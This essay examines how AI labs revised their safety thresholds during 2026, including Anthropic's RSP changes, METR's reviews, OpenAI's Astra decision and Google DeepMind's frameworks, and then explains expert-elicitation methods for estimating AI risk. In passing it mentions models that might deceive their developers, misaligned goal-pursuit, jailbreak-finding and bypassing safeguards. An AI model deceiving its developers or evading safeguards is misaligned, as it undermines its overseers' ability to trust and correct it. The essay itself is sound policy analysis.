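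Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Total risk could then be higher than if nobody had paused. If Anthropic relies on this argument to go ahead when industry-wide risk is high, it has to publish what it knows about its competitors' models and protections, the benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to press for regulation.

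The company has also argued that when crossing a threshold forces a pause, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that no model has crossed it. Koessler and colleagues raised a similar worry about risk estimates. On this view, a softer consequence should lead to more honest assessments.

It is debatable whether earlier versions of the policy gave warning of the change. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its author's personal views and not Anthropic's, notes that the company could always revise the policy, and that the policy had always warned that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not make similar ones. But the post also concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

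The 2024 version included an exception that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore replaced the rule in advance rather than applying the exception. A reader of the 2024 version could have predicted that rivals' actions would affect Anthropic's commitments, but not that Anthropic would drop the pause commitment before the situation it feared had arisen.

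The timing of the rewrite also gives some reason for suspicion, because Anthropic may have been anticipating obligations that would be harder to meet. On February 10, two weeks earlier, it had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic was not rewriting the policy to escape the obligation attached to that threshold, which was to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. It had already promised such reports for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the day of the announcement.

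GovAI's verdict on the rewrite was mixed. Mowshowitz is more sharply critical in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment. If any leading laboratory's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, Mowshowitz expects the laboratory to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. Mowshowitz thinks companies should honour thresholds even when they believe a crossing shouldn't count, because "that is what commitments are for".

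Mowshowitz thinks companies should be able to loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But Mowshowitz proposes setting a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event, and accepting some real drawbacks in the meantime. Mowshowitz also expects the reverse error to be rare, because a laboratory with an obviously dangerous model would probably act as if the model had crossed the threshold even if it technically had not. If so, written thresholds are a poor guide to a company's tolerance, which can be higher or lower than they suggest.

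Anthropic attributed the February change to competition, which does not by itself mean its tolerance is unstable. But it had publicly promised one limit and then adopted another that allowed more discretion, before the event that was supposed to justify the switch had occurred.

### The redefined thresholds of 2026

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research twice since February. Version 3.0 described AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or researchers' productivity. In April, version 3.1 specified the rate of improvement.

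The policy now illustrates the difference with an example in which developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Researchers could become twice as productive without coming close to that gain, because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the substance, but of the two possible readings, it chose the one that models would take longer to meet.

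Version 3.4, in July, dealt with another ambiguity. If easy discoveries were running out, progress without AI tools might fall to half its former pace, and AI tools might only restore that former pace. AI would then have doubled progress compared with a world without it, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count. The pace must be double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant to capture the start of a runaway process in which AI improves AI, and that a steady trend might simply continue.

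The explanation fits the stated purpose, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also described the revisions in its August Risk Report. But a second baseline can only make the threshold harder to cross, and the change came while outside evaluators were struggling to tell whether Anthropic had crossed it.

METR had already reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which concluded that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Part of the case rested on a survey of how employees used the model. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it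 is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR added that the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with its conclusion, but other evidence that had appeared since the model's release persuaded it. This evidence included METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a major field. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

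A test of whether a model had crossed a threshold therefore had the same faults that psychologists find in measures of risk tolerance. If a survey's wording can affect whether employees say a model could replace them, it can also affect whether the company must act, even if the threshold stays the same.

By June, METR (2026) had tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and had been unable to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged, based partly on background trends and information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

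In its August Risk Report, which described the situation as of July 15, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR read the unredacted version and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

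The 1.5 percent gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. METR estimated more broadly that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports this range and quotes Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, who thought, from the same evidence, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. When informed people disagree this much about the measurement, the outcome can depend on the threshold's exact wording and on who applies it.

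Outsiders cannot easily check what happened to laboratory thresholds when models came near them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk.

Anthropic then announced, on November 10, that it had met the threshold. The announcement came in the second amendment to the papers for its stock market listing. In the original papers, on October 26, Anthropic had stated that none of its current models exceeded the threshold, and in the first amendment it had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. As Zinner explains, Anthropic based the announcement on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because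 it refers to a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". On November 9, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the company's overall rate of progress.

This episode is evidence against the most cynical reading of the revisions, that Anthropic rewrote the threshold in July to avoid ever crossing it. The company gave up any such advantage within about four months, based on a forecast it could have kept private for longer. The declaration also supports the company's argument about incentives, because it came after the automatic pause had been removed. But a company preparing to sell shares can face legal trouble for hiding important facts from investors, so the softer consequence may not be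 why Anthropic made the declaration.

The consequences of crossing the threshold were softer. Under the 2023 commitment, Anthropic would have had to show adequate protections or pause. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold brings an external review of any heavily redacted Risk Report, along with the company's own plans for security research, monitoring of its AI development and tests of its models' behaviour. The stricter standards remain recommendations unless one of the policy's special commitments about competitors applies.

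Less than three weeks later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. Eadicicco (2026) reported the pause on November 30 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No threshold in the policy clearly required it, although since version 3.1 the policy has stated that the company may pause whenever it sees fit. Anthropic was more cautious than the policy's wording alone would have led someone to predict.

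The new pause is narrower than the one in the 2023 commitment, which covered development as well as deployment. Anthropic chose the new pause voluntarily and can end it at will. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing it, the company's chief executive calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but promises that the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely (Amodei, 2026). Earlier that month, ABC News had reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

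Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Since version 3.3 in May 2026, a model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic said this tracked the threat better. Mowshowitz accepts that a shortage of experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that the new wording leaves out other ways a model could help. If there are other ways, a model that would have crossed the old threshold could add the same risk without crossing the new one.

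With version 3.4 still current in December, Anthropic has kept the wording of its automated-research threshold since declaring it met.

Some of Anthropic's other public goals have held up well. In February 2026, the company aimed to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards that would match the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find flaws through its bug bounty programme. It was only moderately confident of success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic graded its own work, and the goal did not require it to hold back a product, so this is a weaker test of resolve than a threshold that blocks a release.

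### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was rated "medium" or lower, and to continue developing one only if the rating was "high" or lower. The April 2025 version replaced these ratings with the High and Critical capability thresholds. It also dropped persuasion from the tracked categories, and OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies. This loosened the rule in a category where OpenAI had rated several of its models medium, one step below the level that would have blocked their release.

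OpenAI did keep to its High threshold for biology when a model came near it. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm, but activated the required safeguards as a precaution, much as Anthropic had done two months earlier.

The first test of the Critical threshold came in 2026. In cybersecurity, a model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model, and paused. On August 18, after a related security incident, it announced that it would rewrite the framework. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it designated the model Critical, and later released it on a restricted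 basis.

OpenAI did not loosen its Critical threshold to accommodate the model. Its existing rule was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified what the safeguards must achieve. The pause on August 7 fits that rule and arguably goes beyond it, because OpenAI had not yet decided that the model was Critical. It then had more than three weeks to find reasons for a lower rating, which would have spared it much trouble. Instead it applied its highest category, which meant accepting a limited release of a valuable product.

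The safeguards are harder to judge. The 2025 framework left the standard for Critical models open, so OpenAI had to write the most demanding part of the rule while it had a particular model waiting. Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to set their limits in advance to avoid this position.

The announced rewrite cannot be classified yet, because OpenAI had not published the new version by early December. The company announced it eleven days after finding that it could not rule out the Critical level and two weeks before the designation, which is when one would expect a change if its tolerance were unstable. But an incident that exposes weaknesses in a framework is also a good reason to revise it, and the new version could be stricter. Once it is published, the most informative comparison will be between its requirements for Critical models and what OpenAI did with Astra. If the two match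 exactly, the company may have made its own conduct the standard.

### Google DeepMind's revisions

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times. In February 2025 it added recommended security levels for each critical capability level, and a way of dealing with models that might deceive their developers. In September 2025 it added a critical level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. The two companies had looked at similar technology and made opposite choices, which suggests that neither choice followed from the evidence alone. Google DeepMind extended the framework again in April 2026 by adding "tracked" levels.

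Most of these changes made the framework broader or stricter. The September version is a partial exception because Google also reworded several existing critical levels, which it said sharpened the definitions. Earlier that year, Gemini 2.5 models had reached early-warning levels for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google disclosed both results. Early-warning levels are meant to be triggered before a model reaches a critical level. Google's rewording, like Anthropic's, therefore came when models were approaching the critical levels. It could reflect what Google had learned from the tests or a wish for more latitude.

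Google's record looks steadier than Anthropic's, but it is weaker evidence of stable tolerances. Google's framework never contained a promise as firm as Anthropic's original pause commitment, so Google had less to withdraw.

### Tolerances that depend on rivals

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed limits that developers would share. A company with a fixed tolerance would have less need for such an agreement to guide its own conduct, since it could adopt the limit alone. The proposal makes sense if OpenAI would accept a stricter limit provided that its competitors did the same. Its 2025 framework had already suggested this by allowing weaker safeguards after a careless release by another company. Google likewise warned in 2025 that its adoption of its framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

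Amodei has taken a similar position for Anthropic. The November essay proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside companies, and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic has taken some first steps on its own, but the proposals are meant to bind everyone.

A tolerance of this kind has two values. A board might accept a 1 in 10,000 risk if its rivals were bound by the same limit, and 1 in 1,000 if they were not. Two companies with such boards would both operate at 1 in 1,000 until someone arranged an agreement, although both would prefer the stricter limit. An observer who saw only their behaviour would put their tolerance at 1 in 1,000, ten times the risk they would accept under shared rules.

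This dependence on competitors is easiest to check when a company describes it in advance, as Anthropic has in part. Anthropic promises to delay if it is clearly ahead, but only for as long as it keeps a significant lead. If every competitor with a model that can automate AI research can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, Anthropic says it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

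These commitments do not cover the case in which a competitor with weak protections is close behind. Anthropic cited that case as its reason for dropping the pause commitment. In that case, it promises extra disclosure and approvals but no delay.

A company can also offer to accept a stricter limit if others agree to binding rules, but it doesn't have to operate under that limit while no agreement exists. The offer would be better evidence of the company's tolerance if it were a commitment with a named trigger, such as two particular competitors adopting the same limit. Outsiders could then see whether the company kept its word once that happened.

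## How Delphi, SHELF, IDEA and Cooke's method work, and how well

Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining and combining expert judgments. Researchers developed it to avoid faults like those METR found in Anthropic's employee survey, and have used it to estimate quantities that nobody can measure directly, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. Delphi, SHELF, IDEA and Cooke's method are four of the best-known versions.

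All four consult several experts and have them answer privately before they learn what the others think. Private first answers help to prevent groupthink and deference to dominant personalities, according to Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*. The methods differ mainly in what happens next:

| Method | After the private answers | Source of the group's answer | Needs test questions? |
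|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Experts see anonymous feedback and answer again | Median or mean of the last round | No |
| SHELF | Experts discuss their answers | A distribution they agree on | No |
| IDEA | Experts discuss, then answer privately again | An average of the second answers | Only to weight experts by performance |
| Cooke's method | The first answers stand | An average weighted by performance | Yes |

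The usual advice is to recruit four to ten experts. Hanea and colleagues report that neither credentials nor peer recommendations predict how well someone judges uncertain facts, so they advise choosing people with varied knowledge and backgrounds. A company that filled a panel with its most senior safety researchers might get worse estimates than one that chose a more varied group.

### Delphi

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed Delphi in the late 1940s. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, then sends back an anonymous summary of their answers, such as the median and range, often with some of the experts' reasons. The experts can revise their answers, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing.

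Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one, and lets anyone change their mind without embarrassment. It also gives the facilitator a lot of influence, because experts who don't meet see only what the facilitator passes on. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, part of a forecasting textbook, notes that a good facilitator can greatly improve the chances of success.

The best-known tally of the evidence comes from a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. It compares Delphi groups with "statistical" groups, in which researchers combine the answers of people who have not interacted. Delphi groups did better in 12 studies and worse in 2, with 2 ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in 5 studies and worse in 1, with 2 ties. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures.

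The evidence that Delphi does better than statistical groups is fairly convincing. Leaving out ties, Delphi would win 12 to 2 or better less than 1 percent of the time if the two methods were equally good. Its advantage over ordinary discussion is less certain, because Delphi would win 5 to 1 or better about 11 percent of the time even if it were no better. The tallies also don't show how large the improvements were.

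Rowe and Wright warn that the typical laboratory Delphi differs in important ways from the original method, so its results are hard to generalise. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published alongside their review, adds that there were few validation studies and that many of them did not describe the relevant conditions, so it was hard to tell which parts of the procedure improved accuracy.

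### SHELF

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts meet to estimate a quantity, such as how many serious cyberattacks will use AI next year. After training in probability, each expert privately gives the lowest and highest plausible numbers, then a median, then lower and upper quartiles. Asking for the extremes first is meant to reduce anchoring and overconfidence.

One expert might give a range of 0 to 400, a median of 100, and quartiles of 60 and 160. This means they think the number is equally likely to fall below 60, between 60 and 100, between 100 and 160, or above 160. The facilitator fits a probability distribution to each expert's figures and shows the group all the curves. The experts then explain their reasoning and discuss where they differ.

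The facilitator asks the experts what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so they do not have to agree with each other. If one expert has data and the others have only hunches, the observer can side with that expert, and the answer need not be a compromise. The facilitator then reads back some implications of the resulting curve, such as a 5 percent chance of more than 250 attacks, and the group adjusts the curve if these seem wrong.

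O'Hagan's *SHELF* describes an extension for estimating one quantity conditional on another. A panel on AI could use it to estimate the harm from cyberattacks at each of several levels of model capability. This would separate disagreements about how much harm a capability would cause from disagreements about when models will have it.

SHELF is popular, but researchers have done little to test its accuracy. The experts agree on a single distribution as a group, so nobody can later recalculate it with different weights or see whether each expert's own judgment improved. The first direct test of SHELF's accuracy that Hanea and colleagues knew of appeared in 2020 and involved three experts.

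### IDEA

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts investigate the question and give private estimates. They then see one another's answers and discuss the evidence, while a facilitator encourages them to look for reasons they might be wrong. Afterwards, each expert gives a second private estimate, without having to agree with the others, and an analyst averages these second estimates.

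When estimating the probability of a single event, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. The bounds are meant to make experts consider how they could be wrong, and analysts should use only the best estimate in later calculations. Hanea and colleagues think it is sensible to expect the bounds to improve the best estimate, but say this has not been tested enough.

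Every expert answers twice, so researchers can measure how the discussion affected their answers. In the data sets that Hanea and colleagues describe, experts stayed close to their first answers and moved only when they heard good reasons. Discussion sometimes improved individual judgments and usually improved the group's. The results are encouraging, but several of the studies come from people who helped develop IDEA, including Hanea and Hemming.

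Discussion can also expose differences in how experts interpret a question before they give their final estimates, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. If one expert counts any attack in which someone used a chatbot as "AI-enabled" and another counts only attacks that would have failed without AI, averaging their estimates is pointless.

### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by how well they do on test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values.

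Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert*, defines the calibration score as

*C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))*

Here *N* is the number of questions, *pᵢ* is the share of true values that should fall in bin *i*, and *sᵢ* is the share that did. The sum measures how much the two sets of shares differ. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, calculated from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Higher scores are better.

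Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and 2, 3, 3 and 2 of the true values fall in the four bins. Each outer bin contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05), or 0.277, to the sum, and each inner bin contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45), or −0.122. The total is 0.311, and multiplying by 2*N*, or 20, gives 6.2. A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least this large about 10 percent of the time, so the expert scores 0.10.

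| True values in each bin | 2*N* × sum | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

No expert can score above 0.83 with ten questions, because a perfect score would require 4.5 true values to fall in a bin, which is impossible. In the last row, six of the expert's ten 90 percent ranges missed the true value, compared with four in the row above. Those two extra misses cut the score by a factor of 56. The chi-square calculation is also only approximate with so few questions.

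A well-calibrated expert can still give ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke's method also gives each expert an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined judgment the best score on the test questions. Calibration scores largely determine the weights because they vary much more than information scores.

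Many experts are poorly calibrated, even in their own fields. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that about three-quarters of 530 experts in 49 studies had calibration scores below 0.05. This is a strong argument for some kind of test.

### Whether weighting by performance helps

Weights will look good on the questions used to set them. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) therefore split the test questions from 33 studies in every possible way, using 80 percent to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two were equally good. In a later update by Cooke and colleagues, performance weights won in 42 of 49 studies.

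But "beat" here means a higher score for calibration multiplied by information. In the update, performance weights had an average calibration score of 0.43 on the held-out questions, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Performance weights scored higher overall because their ranges were much more informative. Colson and Cooke had found about twice as much information, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide. This may be a good trade for planning a fishery, but a safety team might prefer the wider ranges, because missing a catastrophic outcome would be far worse than having a vague estimate.

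Most of the gain in central estimates also came from the simpler step of combining experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median. The most common way to combine experts is to average their best guesses. Cooke and colleagues found that this produced errors 1.46 times as large as equal weighting of full distributions and 1.65 times as large as performance weighting. By these figures, performance weighting reduced errors by about 12 percent compared with equal weighting.

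Earlier tests by other researchers found weaker evidence for performance weights. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Using the same approach, Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none in a later analysis of 40.

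Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose a coin has landed heads five times and tails five times. One expert gave heads an 80 percent chance and another gave it 20 percent, so they deserve equal weights and their combined forecast is 50 percent. If the researcher removes one of the tails, the expert who favours heads does better on the remaining nine tosses and gets four times the other's weight. The combined forecast then gives the removed tail only a 32 percent chance. If the researcher removes a head instead, the forecast gives heads only a 32 percent chance.

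The reply is sound, but it explains the earlier results only if the bias in those data was large enough. Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. For each study, they created artificial experts by shuffling the answers among the panel's members 1,000 times. If the differences were due to luck, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was in the top 5 percent of the shuffled results, when chance would put only two or three there. Experts seem to differ in skill, although it seems that luck alone could account for the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

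A more basic objection is that ten questions are too few to measure anyone's calibration. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts would take 1,546 judgments. The weights can also depend heavily on the format of the questions. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) gave three specialists ten test questions as part of an elicitation on a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. Six questions asked for percentages and four for a number of people out of 100,000. One specialist did so badly that they got no weight, but would have had the largest weight, 0.45, without the four questions about 100,000 people.

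### How to average very small probabilities

An analyst who averages experts' answers also has to choose a type of average. This hardly matters when the answers are close together, but estimates of catastrophic risk often differ by factors of a thousand or more. Suppose one expert puts the annual risk at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million:

| Type of average | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | About 1 in 200 |
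| Geometric mean | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harmonic mean | About 1 in 500,000 |

If the limit were 1 in 10,000, the same two opinions could give a combined estimate of fifty times the limit, the limit itself, or one-fiftieth of it, depending on how they were averaged. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimate. The geometric mean gives every tenfold difference equal weight, but it falls to zero if any expert answers zero.

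For ranges, good evidence supports averaging the experts' full distributions arithmetically. Many analysts average percentiles instead, but if one expert's 90 percent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider very unlikely. Colson and Cooke report that ranges combined by averaging percentiles failed a calibration test at the 5 percent level in 18 of the 33 studies. No similar record exists for one-off probabilities of catastrophe, so a panel should choose its averaging rule before anyone sees the estimates.

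### Direct comparisons

Researchers have rarely given the same questions to the same people under different methods. Williams and colleagues did so with the three specialists, who each answered the ten test questions alone, then met and answered them again using SHELF. The researchers also calculated what equal weights and Cooke's method would have produced from the private answers. For Cooke's method, they set the weights for each question using the other nine.

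| | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Cooke's method | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF did best on the two scores based on the whole distribution, while Cooke's method had the most accurate medians. Combining answers by any method usually beat relying on the best specialist. But SHELF had an unfair advantage, because the specialists had already seen the questions once. On two questions, they moved closer to the truth after thinking harder about the time period in the question, which they might have done alone. Three specialists and ten questions are also too few to show which method is best, and Hanea and colleagues knew of no comparison large enough to do so.

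Whether experts are questioned in person or online may matter less than the procedure used. Cruickshank (2018) compared face-to-face interviews with an online survey in *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter?*, using student volunteers and questions on topics such as basketball attendance. The results did not differ significantly where they were directly comparable. This is mildly reassuring for an AI panel spread over several countries, although answering those questions is very different from judging a classified or commercially secret risk.

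### Accuracy, agreement and repeatability

Experts on a panel can agree closely by the end without the panel being accurate or repeatable. A panel is accurate if its answers match what happens, and repeatable if another panel recruited and run in the same way would give the same answers. Reports on expert panels often mention how closely the experts agreed, which readers can easily mistake for evidence that the experts were right.

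In a Delphi exercise, experts can move closer to agreement without learning anything new about the risk itself. Suppose five experts put a risk at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. In each round, they see the median and move their estimates halfway towards it on a logarithmic scale. The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest falls from 10,000 to 100 after one round and to 10 after two, while the median stays at 1 in 10,000.

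People change their answers in response to feedback that contains no information. In a Delphi study that Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant described in 1971, participants at first rated one statement below average. After the researchers gave them false feedback showing a high rating, they rated it above average in the next round. Anonymity protects panellists from pressure by a particular person, but they still learn the majority's view, or what the facilitator says it is.

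Convergence can also be a good sign. If people who know little move towards the group while those with good evidence keep their answers, the median will tend to move towards the truth. An organiser can look for this by recording why people changed their answers. A new estimate deserves more trust if someone changed it because they had forgotten a relevant fact, such as that the model has no internet access, but not if they changed it only because they were far from the others.

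Discussion can make a panel look better while making it less repeatable. Suppose that experts' answers typically vary by a factor of ten, and let *r* be the share of this variation that depends on which panel a person joined. One panel might happen to include a persuasive pessimist, for example, and another a persuasive optimist. On a logarithmic scale, with *σ* as the standard deviation of all the answers, the average of a panel of *n* people has a variance of

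*σ²(r + (1 − r)/n)*

For panels of ten, this gives:

| Share of variation due to the panel (*r*) | Typical variation within a panel | A third of pairs of panels differ by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.5 | 5 times | 11 times |

Members of each panel in the second row appear to agree more with one another, but the panels differ much more from each other. Adding members would reduce those differences only slightly, because only part of the variance shrinks as *n* grows. The figures are invented, but the mock juries and judges' panels described earlier suggest that group members can strongly influence one another.

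The only way to measure repeatability is to run the procedure again with different people. Paul Shekelle and colleagues (1998) did this with the modified form of Delphi that medical panels use to decide when an operation is appropriate. They ran three parallel panels for hysterectomy and three for heart bypass and similar operations. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between panels was only about 0.5 in identifying unnecessary operations, and about 0.8 in identifying heart operations that patients needed but had not received. Doctors have far more evidence about these operations than anyone has about AI catastrophe.

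### Uses for AI risk

SaferAI, the nonprofit that graded the company frameworks, has used elicitation to estimate the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. In 2025 it published nine risk models that break attacks into steps. Each risk model required estimates of how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts supplied these estimates through a Delphi study, using AI models' scores on cybersecurity benchmarks as a guide. SaferAI also obtained estimates from language models playing experts, then combined the uncertainties by repeated random sampling.

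In this design, experts estimate quantities they can reason about, instead of the probability of a catastrophe. It also shows which step an estimate depends on. But benchmark scores measure what a model can do in a test, and the experts still have to judge how those results translate into successful attacks. If they all overrate the benchmark, their estimates can agree closely and still be wrong.

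The Forecasting Research Institute also assembles panels of experts and skilled forecasters on subjects including AI progress and bioweapons (*About FRI*). In a 2025 study of biological risk, it surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The median estimate was that this risk would be 1.5 percent if language models could match a top team of virologists on a difficult troubleshooting test, but 0.4 percent if there were also stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

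These answers are more useful than one overall probability because they cover the same harm under several conditions. A regulator can see that the median expert expected the capability to raise the risk fivefold and the safeguards to remove most of the increase. The ratios between the probabilities may also be more reliable than the probabilities themselves, since people in other studies ranked risks more consistently than they estimated them.

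Most participants in the same study did not expect language models to match the virologists until after 2030, but testing suggested that one model had already done so by April 2025. The experts' conditional estimate therefore applied to the present, five years or more earlier than most of them had expected. They could still be right about epidemics, but their error about the pace of AI should lower confidence in forecasts that depend on both.

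Requiring consensus would have hidden the lasting gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the institute's earlier tournament, because the facilitator would have had to choose one group's estimate or a number in between. Hanea and colleagues note that some researchers prefer to give decision makers several estimates when experts belong to different schools of thought.

### The missing test questions

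Cooke's method depends on test questions that resemble the real ones. An analyst can ask a panel on sea-level rise about recent ice measurements, but can't ask a panel on AI catastrophe about past catastrophes because there haven't been any. The nearest substitutes are questions such as how many software flaws criminals will exploit next quarter, or how a new model will score on a dangerous-capability test.

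These questions would at least identify people whose 90 percent ranges are much too narrow, but a typical study has ten questions, which is too few to show who can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. Suppose an expert says that each of many independent events has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Even if none of them happened, researchers would need about 3,000 such events to rule out a true rate of 1 in 1,000 at the usual 5 percent level.

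Skill at one type of question may also fail to carry over to another. In the institute's tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was unrelated to their beliefs about existential risk, so weighting them by accuracy would have done little to settle the dispute between optimists and pessimists. It might have made the combined estimate look more scientific without making it more accurate.

A panel can still use test questions to check its experts' judgment on the parts of a risk model for which there is past data. If a catastrophe requires someone to steal an AI model, bypass its safeguards and then carry out an attack, data on thefts and jailbreaks can test experts on the first two steps. Estimates for the attack itself, the step with the least evidence, would still depend on untested judgment.

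### Language models as panellists

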